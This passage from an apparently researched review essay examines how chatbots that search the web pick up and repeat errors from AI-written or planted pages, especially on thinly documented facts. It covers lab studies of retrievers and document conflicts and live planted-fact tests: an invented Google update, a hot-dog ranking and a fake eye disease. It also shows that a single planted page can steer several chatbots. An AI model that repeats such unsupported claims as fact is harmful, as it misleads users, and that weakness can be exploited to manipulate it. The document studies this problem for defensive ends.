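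Even 10% is only a quarter of what Druck and Smith found for ChatGPT in January. Differences in the detectors and in how mixed pages were treated explain some of the gap, but differences in the questions probably explain more. Health and politics have extensive official coverage, and government sites supplied a third of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited sites. On this evidence, the AI-written share of a chatbot's references can vary several-fold with the subject, so an average from one set of questions does not reliably predict the share for another.

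Allaham and Diakopoulos also found AI text concentrated on rarely cited sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The rest of those pages came from many sites, most of which the four systems cited only once or twice. This matches the pattern Visokay and colleagues found across the web and suggests that a chatbot is more likely to rely on AI-written pages when the major sites do not answer a question.

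None of these studies compared the share of AI-written pages with the number of human sources for each fact. A researcher could do this by choosing several hundred facts with known answers, such as the opening dates of bridges in a county archive, and finding every page that states each one. The researcher would then have to determine which human-written pages were independent and which AI-written pages gave the wrong date. If each bridge had only one or two pages, a detector that misses 30% of AI text would misclassify all the evidence for many bridges.

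## Laboratory experiments on which pages AI systems retrieve and believe

Counts of AI-written pages show what an AI system could find, but not what it does with a page that is wrong. To study that, researchers supply the documents themselves, so they know which ones a model wrote and which contain errors. A chatbot repeats an error from a web search only if its search component picks a page containing the error and the model then uses that page's answer instead of the alternatives, including the answer it would have given without searching. Researchers sometimes say that a model "believes" a page, meaning only that it repeats what the page states. An error can also reach a model through training, but only if the training text contains it often enough for the model to learn it.

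### Synthetic pages among search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added AI-written pages to real search results. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with checked answers, and collected ten web pages for each question through Google. They treated these as the originals, although some may already have been AI-written. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model that a mass publisher might use, then wrote twenty more pages per question. For each page, it combined a random selection of the originals and was told to write like a search-optimisation specialist, using distinctive keywords from the originals. The researchers added these pages one at a time until they made up two-thirds of the pool.

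At each stage, a ranker chose ten pages from the pool, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. Yu and colleagues tried two rankers. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores pages by how often they contain the question's words, with extra weight for rare words. The other was GPT-5-nano, which ranked pages by meaning. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with those in MS MARCO.

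| Synthetic share of the pool | Exposure share, keyword ranker | Exposure share, model ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | Correct answers, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At every stage, synthetic pages made up a larger share of the top ten than of the pool. When two-thirds of the pool was synthetic, the answering model typically received eight synthetic pages and two originals, the same mix as in the footbridge example. The model's answers were still about as accurate as before.

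The most likely reason is that the synthetic pages were more often correct than the originals. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. A page that combines several sources can pick up the right answer from any of them, so combining ten mediocre pages can produce a better one. This doesn't work if the right answer is only in a county archive, because none of the source pages would contain it.

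Yu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with misleading pages. This time the model wrote an attention-seeking draft without seeing the originals and replaced names and facts with plausible false ones. These pages never made up more than 0.1% of the model ranker's top ten. With the keyword ranker, they made up 14% of the top ten when a third of the pool was misleading, 24% when half was and 19% when two-thirds was. Even then, no more than 0.5% of the answering model's citations were to misleading pages. Its accuracy with the keyword ranker fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which may partly be chance.

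The model ranker probably rejected the misleading pages because clickbait written without the originals fitted the questions poorly, so the result may not show that a good model can recognise false pages. GPT-5-mini judged 38.4% of the misleading pages correct despite the rewriting, and the ranker excluded those too. The walking website's page with the wrong date has no such weakness, because it is about the right bridge and answers the question directly. It also shows no sign of an attempt to mislead.

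The rankers also always had ten original pages for ten places, so they could leave out every synthetic page. They couldn't do this with a thinly sourced fact. With only two human-written pages about the footbridge, the exposure share for ten places is at least 80%, however good the ranker is. More generally, if a system fills k places and only h human-written pages exist, the exposure share is at least (k − h)/k. The answering model also benefited from the supply of original pages, which made up more than seven of its ten pages even in the worst case.

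These experiments therefore show how AI-written pages compete with a reasonable supply of other pages, but not what happens when there are few or no other pages. Yu and colleagues have published their code, so another team could cut the originals from ten to two, one or none and see whether the misleading pages still fail.

### Whether search systems prefer AI-written text

The synthetic pages in the first condition contained keywords chosen to help them rank, so their success doesn't show that search systems prefer AI-written text as such. Sunhao Dai and colleagues claimed in 2024 that dense retrievers do have this preference, which they called source bias. Dense retrievers turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. When Llama 2 rewrote human-written passages without changing their meaning, the retrievers tended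 to rank the rewritten versions higher.

One explanation for retrievers' preference for AI-written text is that its wording tends to be predictable. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers built on language models overrate passages with low perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's wording is. If that were the full explanation, the preference would be hard to avoid, because most dense retrievers are built on language models.

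Later tests suggest that retrievers' bias toward AI-written text comes from training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the bias and noticed that every retriever showing it had trained on MS MARCO, a dataset developers commonly use to teach retrievers which passages answer a question. They compared retrievers before and after this training. On a set of scientific claims, an early version of a retriever called Contriever put the relevant human-written passage first 27.7% of the time and the AI-written one 22.7% of the time. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%, and the same reversal occurred on a set of general questions.

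Other early versions had no consistent preference. One, E5, favoured AI-written passages about scientific claims by 20.3% to 5.3%, but human-written passages on general questions by 33.2% to 19.7%. Xion and Nejdl adapted a perplexity measure to the retrievers themselves and found that it agreed with relevance only about as often as it would by chance. But training on AI-written passages produced a strong preference for them, so the bias could grow if developers train future retrievers on a web with more AI text.

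*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant favoured AI-written text on all 14 datasets, although nine of the 70 differences could be due to chance. The other eight, which included several general-purpose models, gave mixed results.

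Huang and colleagues think the training examples contain a shortcut. In MS MARCO, passages marked as relevant have more predictable wording than the others and use slightly more specific words. AI-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same ways, so a retriever that learns to score passages with these features higher also scores AI text higher. Part of the evidence is weak, because across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, neither feature had a correlation stronger than 0.033 with a retriever's score. The two features can therefore explain only a tiny part of the ranking, though they may stand in for others that are harder to measure. Balancing the features in training reduced the preference for AI text, as did removing part of the retriever's numerical representation of each passage.

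Keyword rankers don't share a consistent bias either, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). Whether a real chatbot's search component favours AI-written pages depends on how its developers built it, which outsiders usually don't know.

The preference matters less for a thinly sourced fact. All these experiments pair an AI-written passage with a human-written one that has the same meaning, so the retriever only has to choose between them. For the footbridge, it first has to find any page that gives the date.

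Dense retrievers can do poorly on obscure subjects. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing retrieval methods on questions about subjects of differing prominence, using Wikipedia as the search collection. For the best-known subjects, the best dense retriever found a passage containing the answer within its top ten results 89.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% for BM25. For the most obscure subjects, the best dense retriever did so 55.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for BM25. The gap was much smaller on a second set of questions, where dense retrievers and BM25 performed about equally on obscure subjects.

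Rare names that look alike cause part of the difficulty. A dense retriever represents a name by its meaning, and it may barely distinguish John X from John XIX. Zhang and colleagues trained a retriever on artificial questions about obscure subjects and raised its success rate to 74.5%. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but this retriever still missed the answer in about a quarter of cases, even though it was searching one tidy encyclopedia. On the open web, when a retriever misses the right page, another page can take its place in the results, and that page may be AI-written and wrong.

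### Pages written by the model that finds them

Druck and Smith studied a narrower form of the loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. Each simulation began with a question and at least five real web pages. The model answered the question ten times from those pages, then expanded one answer into an online article. The researchers replaced one of the original pages with this article and asked the question again. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds.

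They also ran a harsher version, which replaced all the original pages at once, and a more realistic one, which added the new articles to a pool and let a search tool choose from it. In total they ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 1,216 (79.6%) ended in what they call collapse. For questions comparing products or places, collapse means that all ten answers name exactly the same ones. For questions asking for advice, it means that a judging model classified the sampled answers as paraphrases of one another.

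In the one-at-a-time version, about 3% of the 101 comparison questions had collapsed at the start. This rose to 22.8% after a single article by the model replaced one of the original pages, and to 88.1% by the end. In the more realistic version with a search tool, 77.2% of the same questions collapsed. When Druck and Smith added no articles by the model, the answers varied only as much as they would by chance.

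The model used its own articles far more than the other pages. In the second round, it cited 38.9% of them, but only 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Its articles tended to answer the question more directly, which might have explained the difference, so Druck and Smith compared only pages that a judging model had given full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these pages, the model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the original pages. In a statistical analysis that controlled for eight measures of quality, a page was about 26 percentage points more likely to be cited if the same model had written it, while being written by another AI made no detectable difference.

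This result is narrower than a general preference for AI text. Suppose one chatbot invents the footbridge's date and the walking website publishes it. The page might influence that chatbot especially strongly and others only as much as an ordinary page would, though Druck and Smith didn't test whether one model favours articles by another. But the website's owner probably rewrote the answer, and Druck and Smith can't tell whether the model favoured its own articles for their style or their substance. If it was the substance, a page in the owner's own words would have the same effect, and no detector of AI text would find it.

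A product or place that appeared in about half of the pages tended to appear in nearly all the answers. Even those in every first-round answer later disappeared about 7–10% of the time, and different ones survived when the researchers reran the same question. Chance differences in what the model wrote early on could therefore determine what it recommended later.

Druck and Smith measured how similar the answers were, not whether they were true, so their results don't show that the models repeated errors. They also excluded factual questions and any question with fewer than five references, so the results provide little direct evidence about a fact on one or two pages. A version of the experiment suited to such facts would start with pages that give 1911, add one of the model's articles that gives 1923, and count how many answers change.

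Questions whose first answers mentioned many different products or places were less likely to collapse, with a correlation of −0.34. This hints that thinly sourced facts, which have little of that variety, might be more likely to collapse. But the correlation is modest, and a list of recommended restaurants is different enough from a date that the comparison may not hold.

### A model's own answer against a wrong document

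Retrieval only leads to an error if the model uses the wrong page. To test this, researchers first ask a model a question without any documents and record its answer. They then take a document that contains the right answer, change that answer, give the model the altered document, and ask again. If the first answer was right and the second matches the altered document, the document has overridden the model's original answer.

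*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether six models would adopt wrong answers from documents, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Some questions covered very obscure facts, such as the year of a census that counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The researchers made several altered versions of each answer, from slightly wrong to absurd. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer least often (31.3%) and GPT-3.5 most often (62.6%).

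Models were generally less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from their own. GPT-4o answered that a certain congressman had become chairman of a House committee in 1975, a year too early. It switched to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept its original answer when the document gave 1899. The 60.8% is an average over plausible and ridiculous errors, so the rate for plausible ones was higher. A chatbot's guess of 1923 for the footbridge would be one of the plausible ones.

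Models also relied on the document less when they were more confident in their first answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence using the probabilities a language model assigns to the words it produces. For each ten-point rise in this measure, the share of answers taken from the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. The researchers then compared the answers given with and without the document, and kept the one whose probability was higher relative to other answers of its kind. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model also rejected correct documents more often. The method can help only if the model has a good answer of its own.

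*ClashEval*'s 60.8% figure covers questions that the model could already answer, but a model doesn't know the answer for the footbridge. The most relevant result is therefore that when the six models were wrong and the document was right, they adopted the document's answer 79–90% of the time. A model that doesn't know a date has little basis for telling a correct page from a plausible false one, so it may well adopt false ones at a similar rate. This is an inference, because the published comparisons cover only cases in which either the model or the document was right.

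Nearly all the tests used a single document, but Wu and colleagues also tried adding four others on related subjects. With the extra documents, the share of cases in which GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and Claude Opus's share fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. Extra documents seem to weaken the influence of one bad page, which gives well-covered subjects another protection. GPT-4 was also less likely to follow the document when told to use reasonable judgment about it than when told to follow it strictly.

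#### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether text in the prompt changes a model's answers more easily when the subject was rare in its training data. In one example, the model is given a sentence in which one person hugs another, then asked how friendly the two are. If they are Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, what the model has learned about them should affect its answer more than the hug does, whereas for Susie and Alia the hug is the only information it has.

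They measured this with a susceptibility score. Suppose a researcher puts many different statements about a subject in front of a model, one at a time, and looks at how its answer changes. The score is

susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer | statement),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term covers the answers across all the statements together, and the second is the average unpredictability that remains for someone who knows which statement the model read. A score of zero means that the statements make no difference. The highest possible score means that they determine the answer completely.

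Du and colleagues compared real people, places and organisations with invented ones, using 122 types of question. They tested Pythia models, whose training text is public. In one of the larger models, the real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility for 73 of the 122 types when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The difference grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none, perhaps because it had learned little about the real subjects.

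Because the training text is public, they could also count how often each subject appeared within 50 words of the right answer. Subject-answer pairs that appeared together more often tended to have lower susceptibility scores, but the correlation was only −0.23. Scores were almost all low for frequent pairs but ranged from low to very high for rare ones, so a model can be easy to sway on some rare pairs and hard to sway on others.

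Starting a statement with a confident word such as "Definitely" made it more persuasive to the models on yes-or-no questions, but on few of the open ones. On open questions, the most important factor was whether the statement mentioned the subject at all, as an AI-written page about the right bridge would.

#### A test on newer models

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones might be harder to mislead. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, repeated the basic test with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller one from 2024. The models read short lists of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, instead of web pages. The researchers kept each question the same and changed only whether the list contained the right answer, a wrong one, both or neither.

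On questions that the models could answer correctly without help, Qwen gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time after reading a wrong list, and Llama 12.0%. Llama gave a wrong answer in about 20% of these cases and declined to answer in most of the others. Across all the wrong lists, including those about facts the model didn't know, Qwen's rate of wrong answers was 64 percentage points higher than its rate of right ones, compared with 19 points for Llama. Qwen, the newer model, was no safer in this test. Neither model is one of the large commercial systems of 2026, and a list of database facts lacks the clues that a web page has about its author and date.

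The way developers set up a model can make it give many more wrong answers. A technique called AdaCAD gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's answer, on the theory that a document that contradicts the model contains new information. It raised Llama's share of wrong answers in those cases from about 20% to 70%, though it was also the best method when the list was right. Pham Van and Tran point out that you can't tell from the size of a disagreement which side is mistaken.

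They express the choice as odds, much like the calculation for the ten footbridge pages. The odds that the document is right and the model wrong depend on how often each has been right in similar disagreements, multiplied by whatever evidence there is about this one. A rule such as "follow the document" leaves out the first part. Its average score changes in a straight line with π, the share of documents that are right:

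score(π) = π × score on right documents + (1 − π) × score on wrong documents.

Scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Llama with no special method got 55.7 on right lists and −19.1 on wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong lists, it would score 18.3. A rule that works well when nearly all documents are right may work poorly when half are wrong. A chatbot tuned on well-covered subjects, where most search results are accurate, would rely too heavily on the results for the footbridge.

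Pham Van and Tran built a system to avoid this. Before answering, the model writes several notes on the question from memory, on the theory that its guesses will vary more from note to note than its knowledge. With these notes, Qwen's share of right answers on the wrong lists rose from 8.2% to 67.0%, and Llama's from 12.0% to 32.2%. The full system also takes as input an estimate of how often documents are right.

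The system is less useful for thinly sourced facts. Qwen did worse with the system than without it on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, where its own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time. Pham Van and Tran had predicted no benefit there, since the model had little knowledge to combine with the document. The setting for reliability is also hard to choose, because nobody has measured how often pages about footbridges are right.

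Ignoring documents doesn't solve the problem either. When Pham Van and Tran reran *ClashEval*, 89% of the documents contained an altered fact. A method that made Llama rely on its memory scored better than theirs by declining to answer 62% of the questions, but it scored 53.9 points lower on the unaltered documents. A chatbot that ignored every page it found about the footbridge would avoid the false date, but it would also miss the county archive's date if someone put it online.

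### How many mentions a model needs to learn a fact

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in several tests and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this work, add that models tend to mix up obscure facts with more popular ones, which produces another kind of plausible error.

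Later results fit this pattern, including those of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Recent events are the extreme case. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of *ClashEval*'s news questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with the right one.

These studies counted mentions of true facts, but models should learn false ones in much the same way, since nothing in ordinary training text marks a statement as wrong. If eight pages give 1923 for the footbridge and two give 1911, a model probably learns neither date reliably and continues to guess. Bulk publishing doesn't necessarily change this, because a publisher that generates a page for every bridge in the country may produce thousands of wrong dates, but each appears on only one page.

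A model is therefore unlikely to learn an error about a fact this rare, but it still has to get its answer from somewhere. Because it has not learned a reliable date, it has little basis for rejecting the first plausible page that a search returns.

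## Invented facts planted on the live web

In a planted-fact test, someone publishes an invented fact online and checks whether AI systems repeat it. Unlike laboratory experiments in which researchers give the model its documents, these tests require a real search engine to find the page and a commercial chatbot to use it. If nobody has written about the subject before, a system that repeats specific details almost certainly got them from the planted page or a copy of it.

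Accounts of four such tests appeared in the first half of 2026. All four were about things that did not exist, so no human-written page gave a competing answer.

| Who ran the test | When | Invented fact | Pages at the start | Systems that repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almira Osmanovic Thunström | Spring 2024 | An eye condition | Two blog posts and two research papers | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity |
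| Lily Ray | January 2026 | A change to Google's search engine | One blog article | Google's AI Overviews; ChatGPT, with a caveat |
| Thomas Germain | February 2026 | A ranking of hot-dog eaters | One page on a personal website | Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT, but not Claude |
| Jon Goodey | March 2026 | A change to Google's search engine | One LinkedIn article | AI Overviews |

### One page as the only source

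In January 2026 Lily Ray, a specialist in search-engine optimisation, published an AI-written article on her own blog about a Google core update, a broad change to how the company's search engine ranks pages. Google had made no core update that month. As Ray recounts in *The AI Slop Loop*, she included the detail that Google "approved the update between slices of leftover pizza", which no other page could have supplied.

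Within 24 hours, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, confirmed that the update had happened. When Ray asked about the pizza, the summary repeated her detail and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but added that it did not match Google's formal communications. ChatGPT could add that caveat because Google normally announces its core updates, so the lack of an announcement is evidence against one. The lack of an official page about an old footbridge would mean very little, because nobody announces the opening dates of old footbridges.

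Many other sites link to Ray's blog, which has a reputation in her field, and she wondered whether this had given her article an advantage. She had described the problem to Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, who then tried the same thing on a personal website with little traffic. He wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Germain claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. The rest of his ranking mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part.

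The Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, did not. The BBC article treated this as a success for Claude, but Gizmodo points out that Claude may have just been slower to find the page. To tell which explanation was right, Germain would have needed to know whether Claude's search had returned his page.

Germain wrote his page himself and an AI model wrote Ray's, yet Google's systems repeated both within a day. Two tests are too few for a comparison, but they suggest that a page's lack of competition matters more than who wrote it. The simple model of the footbridge gives the same result when a reader finds only false pages.

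Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take Germain's title with an article that ranked her first in a different contest, but the system she tested still named Germain as champion. In an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that the main reason was the number of pages containing his claim. By then the claim appeared on his website, in several blog posts and in his BBC article, even though that article explained that it was false.

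Both claims were invented, but this is the only one of these tests in which two accounts conflicted, and the newer page's claim did not replace the older one. If Germain is right about the reason, a historian who puts the footbridge's correct date online after several pages have given the wrong one might have the same difficulty. This is one anecdote, though, and Germain could not remember whether Notopoulos had tested Google or ChatGPT.

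The successful tests show that one page can be enough to get an AI system to repeat an invented fact, but her failure also shows why they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Each tester tried one or two claims, chose claims that nothing online would contradict, and asked a few systems a handful of questions. People who plant a fact and see nothing happen have little reason to write about it.

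### An AI error that other websites embellished

Jon Goodey, another search specialist, based his test on a real AI error. He was using Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find marketing news for a newsletter. According to SEOPress (2026), it produced a report that a Google core update was under way and attributed it to Barry Schwartz of the trade website Search Engine Roundtable. Schwartz had written no such story, and Perplexity had invented the link to it. Goodey spotted the mistake but published it on LinkedIn anyway to see whether anyone would object.

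Few people did. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* relays his account of what followed. The article reached the first page of Google's results for "Google March update 2026", and AI Overviews presented the update as fact. Several other websites then published long articles about it. One, TechBytes, described a "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter" and a "Discover 2.0 Engine", neither of which was in the news Perplexity had invented. The false update supposedly began on 10 March and Goodey revealed the test on 17 March, so all of this took about a week.

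This is the closest of the four tests to the ordinary loop. The main difference is that Goodey knew the news was false, whereas the owner of the walking website publishes 1923 because nothing about the date looks wrong. A human check that caught Perplexity's error might well miss the error in the date.

The embellished articles are a particular problem for a system that counts sources. Software can group plain copies because they resemble one another, but an article with its own headline, technical terms and advice looks like separate reporting, even though all the articles depended on one mistaken answer. This is true whether people or models wrote them, because no writer could have learned anything about an update that had not happened.

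Search Engine Journal notes that the established trade press ignored the story. This kept the error off the most trusted sites in the field, but it also left searchers with nothing that contradicted the error.

Google then released a real core update, which ran from 27 March to 8 April, according to Solis's *Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US*. After that, questions about the March 2026 core update referred to a real event, but a search could still return pages about the invented one. A false detail such as the "Semantic Filter" could easily be mistaken for part of the real update. Ray also found AI-written articles, published before the update had finished, that claimed to list its winners and losers but named no sites.

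She used a browser extension that displays ChatGPT's searches to watch how it handled the same subject. GPT-5.4, then available only to paying subscribers, went through six rounds of reasoning. It added the names of two recognised specialists, Glenn Gabe and Aleyda Solis, to its searches and restricted some of them to Gabe's own pages. Ray judged the resulting answers better than those of the free model. Searching for named specialists avoids the problem of counting pages, but it needs a subject with known experts. If only two historians have looked into a footbridge, for example, a model is unlikely to be able to name them.

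### Bixonimania

The longest-running test used bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with her team in early 2024. It supposedly turned eyelids pink or dark after too much blue light from screens. The team spread the idea through two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. That article draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's report of the results in Nature in April 2026.

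The team filled the preprints with signs that the work was fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial, funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, on fifty "made-up individuals". The trial's "blue" light has wavelengths that people see as green to red. The preprint also reports results for skin types Q and Z, though the scale runs from I to VI.

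The same paper otherwise looks like a clinical trial, with a control group, tables, significance tests and a section on limitations. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team invented the word. Anyone who skimmed the list would think other researchers had already studied the condition. The abstract never mentions that the participants are made up, so a search system that passed only the abstract to a chatbot would have left out the plainest warnings.

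#### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Another system said the condition affected one person in 90,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

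If a user asks what bixonimania is, the question implies that it exists, and a model may invent a description without having read anything about it. But Smithsonian magazine notes that some answers came from questions about eyelid discoloration and blue light that didn't use the word. Those answers are stronger evidence that a system drew on the planted material, because it could only have got the name there.

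Even then, reaching the invented condition took some persistence. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described red eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, and it suggested other conditions before bixonimania. The well-documented explanations came first, as the calculation for well-covered subjects would predict, and the false one appeared once they had run out.

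The dates suggest that the blog posts alone were enough to get at least one system to describe the condition. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, while Straight Arrow News dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot described the condition nearly two weeks before either scientific-looking paper was online. That surprised Osmanovic Thunström, who had thought there were too few blog posts to have any effect and had expected some filter to keep the preprints out.

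The preprints may still have made later answers more confident. To Vima cites Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who says language models are more likely to elaborate on a falsehood that looks like a medical paper than on one that looks like a social media post.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how text from the web ends up in a model's training data. But the early answers appeared within weeks, so they probably came from retrieval. By 2026, newer models could also have been trained on text about bixonimania, and you can't tell from an answer alone whether the word came from training or retrieval.

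The test also weakens the argument that safeguards will catch most errors on poorly covered subjects. Developers have strong reasons to be careful about health, yet several chatbots described an invented illness as real.

#### From the chatbots to a journal

A paper in the medical journal Cureus also repeated the error, citing one of the preprints and describing bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that this made the chatbots treat it as better established, since a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the name. That is plausible, but nobody could test it by removing the citation and asking the same systems again. The preprint's text showed that the condition was invented, so the researchers who cited it had probably not read it. They may have taken the reference from an AI system, although people copied unread references long before chatbots existed.

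The journal retracted the paper after Nature contacted it. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania were still inconsistent almost two years after the first blog posts. Tangermann reports that in March 2026 its answer to Nature called the condition "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but an answer a few days later described it as real. Perplexity's answer that month called it an emerging disease. OpenAI responded that its models had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Google attributed the earlier answers to older models, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*.

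ChatGPT's reversal is a reason to be cautious about all four tests. Someone who asked only once in March 2026 could have reported either that ChatGPT identified the hoax or that it repeated it as fact. The same caution applies to Claude's single good result with the hot dogs.

### Google's reply, and Ray's answer to it

Google told the BBC that hardly anyone would search for Germain's hot-dog ranking. It said data voids can lead to lower-quality results, and that it was "working to stop AI Overviews showing up in these cases". Ray agreed that data voids contribute to the problem but didn't think they excused it. AI Overviews had been running for two years by then, and had over two billion monthly users by mid-2025. Her main question was when the fix would arrive.

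The ranking is an unusual subject, as Google says, and Gizmodo found that search-trend data for it was flat. But searches on all rarely documented subjects could still add up to a large number, which the planted-fact tests do not estimate. Goodey's test also used a subject that many people in his industry look up, and some users came across bixonimania after entering only ordinary symptoms.

Companies already exploit the same weakness on questions with money at stake. Gizmodo reports Germain's finding that AI answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and firms that sell gold for retirement accounts came directly from press releases. A cannabis brand got an AI system to describe its gummies as "free from side effects". Plenty of pages discuss these products, but independent sources are missing, so a system that measures a void by the number of results would not detect one.

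Withholding the AI answer would probably have stopped Ray's and Germain's claims, since each depended on one new page. The user would then have seen an ordinary list of links, with a personal website at the top that ranked its owner first. Goodey's false update would have been harder to stop, because after a few days several detailed articles supported it and it would have passed any test that only counted pages. A strict rule would also suppress some true answers, such as the footbridge's correct date if only one historian had published it.

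Another approach would be to check claims before repeating them, but Google has rejected a requirement to build fact-checks into search results and YouTube. In a letter to the European Commission cited by Search Engine Journal, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the requirement "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services". Fact-checkers would be of limited use for a footbridge anyway, because they tend to work on claims that many people have heard.

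### How publicity fills a void

Press coverage quickly corrected the hot-dog ranking. When Gizmodo tried Google soon after the BBC article, the AI Overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further questions, it described a "misinformation case" based on fabricated blog posts. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of four well-known reporters, then attributed the claims about Germain mainly to "a single misleading or humorous source", with links to his page and several reports about the test.

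Those links suggest that ChatGPT found the coverage through search, though OpenAI may also have made its own changes. The hoax had worked partly because hardly anyone had written about journalists and hot dogs. For the same reason, a few articles were enough to correct it by changing what a search returned.

Bixonimania followed a similar course over a longer period. The preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues stayed online for almost two years, although it openly listed joke funders. The server withdrew it for "fabricated and non-authentic content" on 10 April 2026, the same month as Nature's report. When Straight Arrow News then asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes, none of them mentioned the condition. When asked about it by name, all three said it was not a real disease. Newer models may partly explain these answers, but ChatGPT had called it real only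 a month earlier, and by then Wikipedia also had an article explaining the hoax.

Germain had also planted on his website a list of the best traffic police at hula-hooping, with invented officers such as Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. This second claim allows a rough comparison because, unlike the hot-dog claim, it didn't make headlines. When his Scientific American interviewer searched for the officers during the interview, AI Overviews still showed praise for Rodriguez for keeping three hoops spinning while she directed traffic. If Google had fixed the general problem, this claim should have disappeared too. The hot-dog answer more likely improved because journalists had written about hot dogs.

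Ordinary errors seldom get this treatment. The testers knew what was false because they had made it up, and they wanted people to find out. Their inventions were also funny enough to interest reporters. Someone who publishes a wrong date by mistake doesn't know there is anything to correct, and newspapers are unlikely to report that a website gave the wrong date for a footbridge.

Removing the original page may not be enough either. Ray deleted her article after people told her they had seen its claims in news feeds and on sites that automatically copy other pages. An expert's public correction can also fail if few others repeat it. Chatbots were still describing a "Perspectives" update months after Ray pointed out on social media that it never happened.

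## Audits of what chatbots cite on obscure questions

Planted-fact tests show that one false page can reach a chatbot's answers, but not how often such pages turn up when nobody has planted anything. Audits come closer to measuring that. Auditors write a fixed set of questions, put them to chatbots that the public uses, and label each answer by hand, recording, for example, whether it confirms a false claim and which pages it cites. If scarce sources are the problem, unreliable pages should appear more often as the questions become more obscure.

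### Thirteen questions about Kremlin claims

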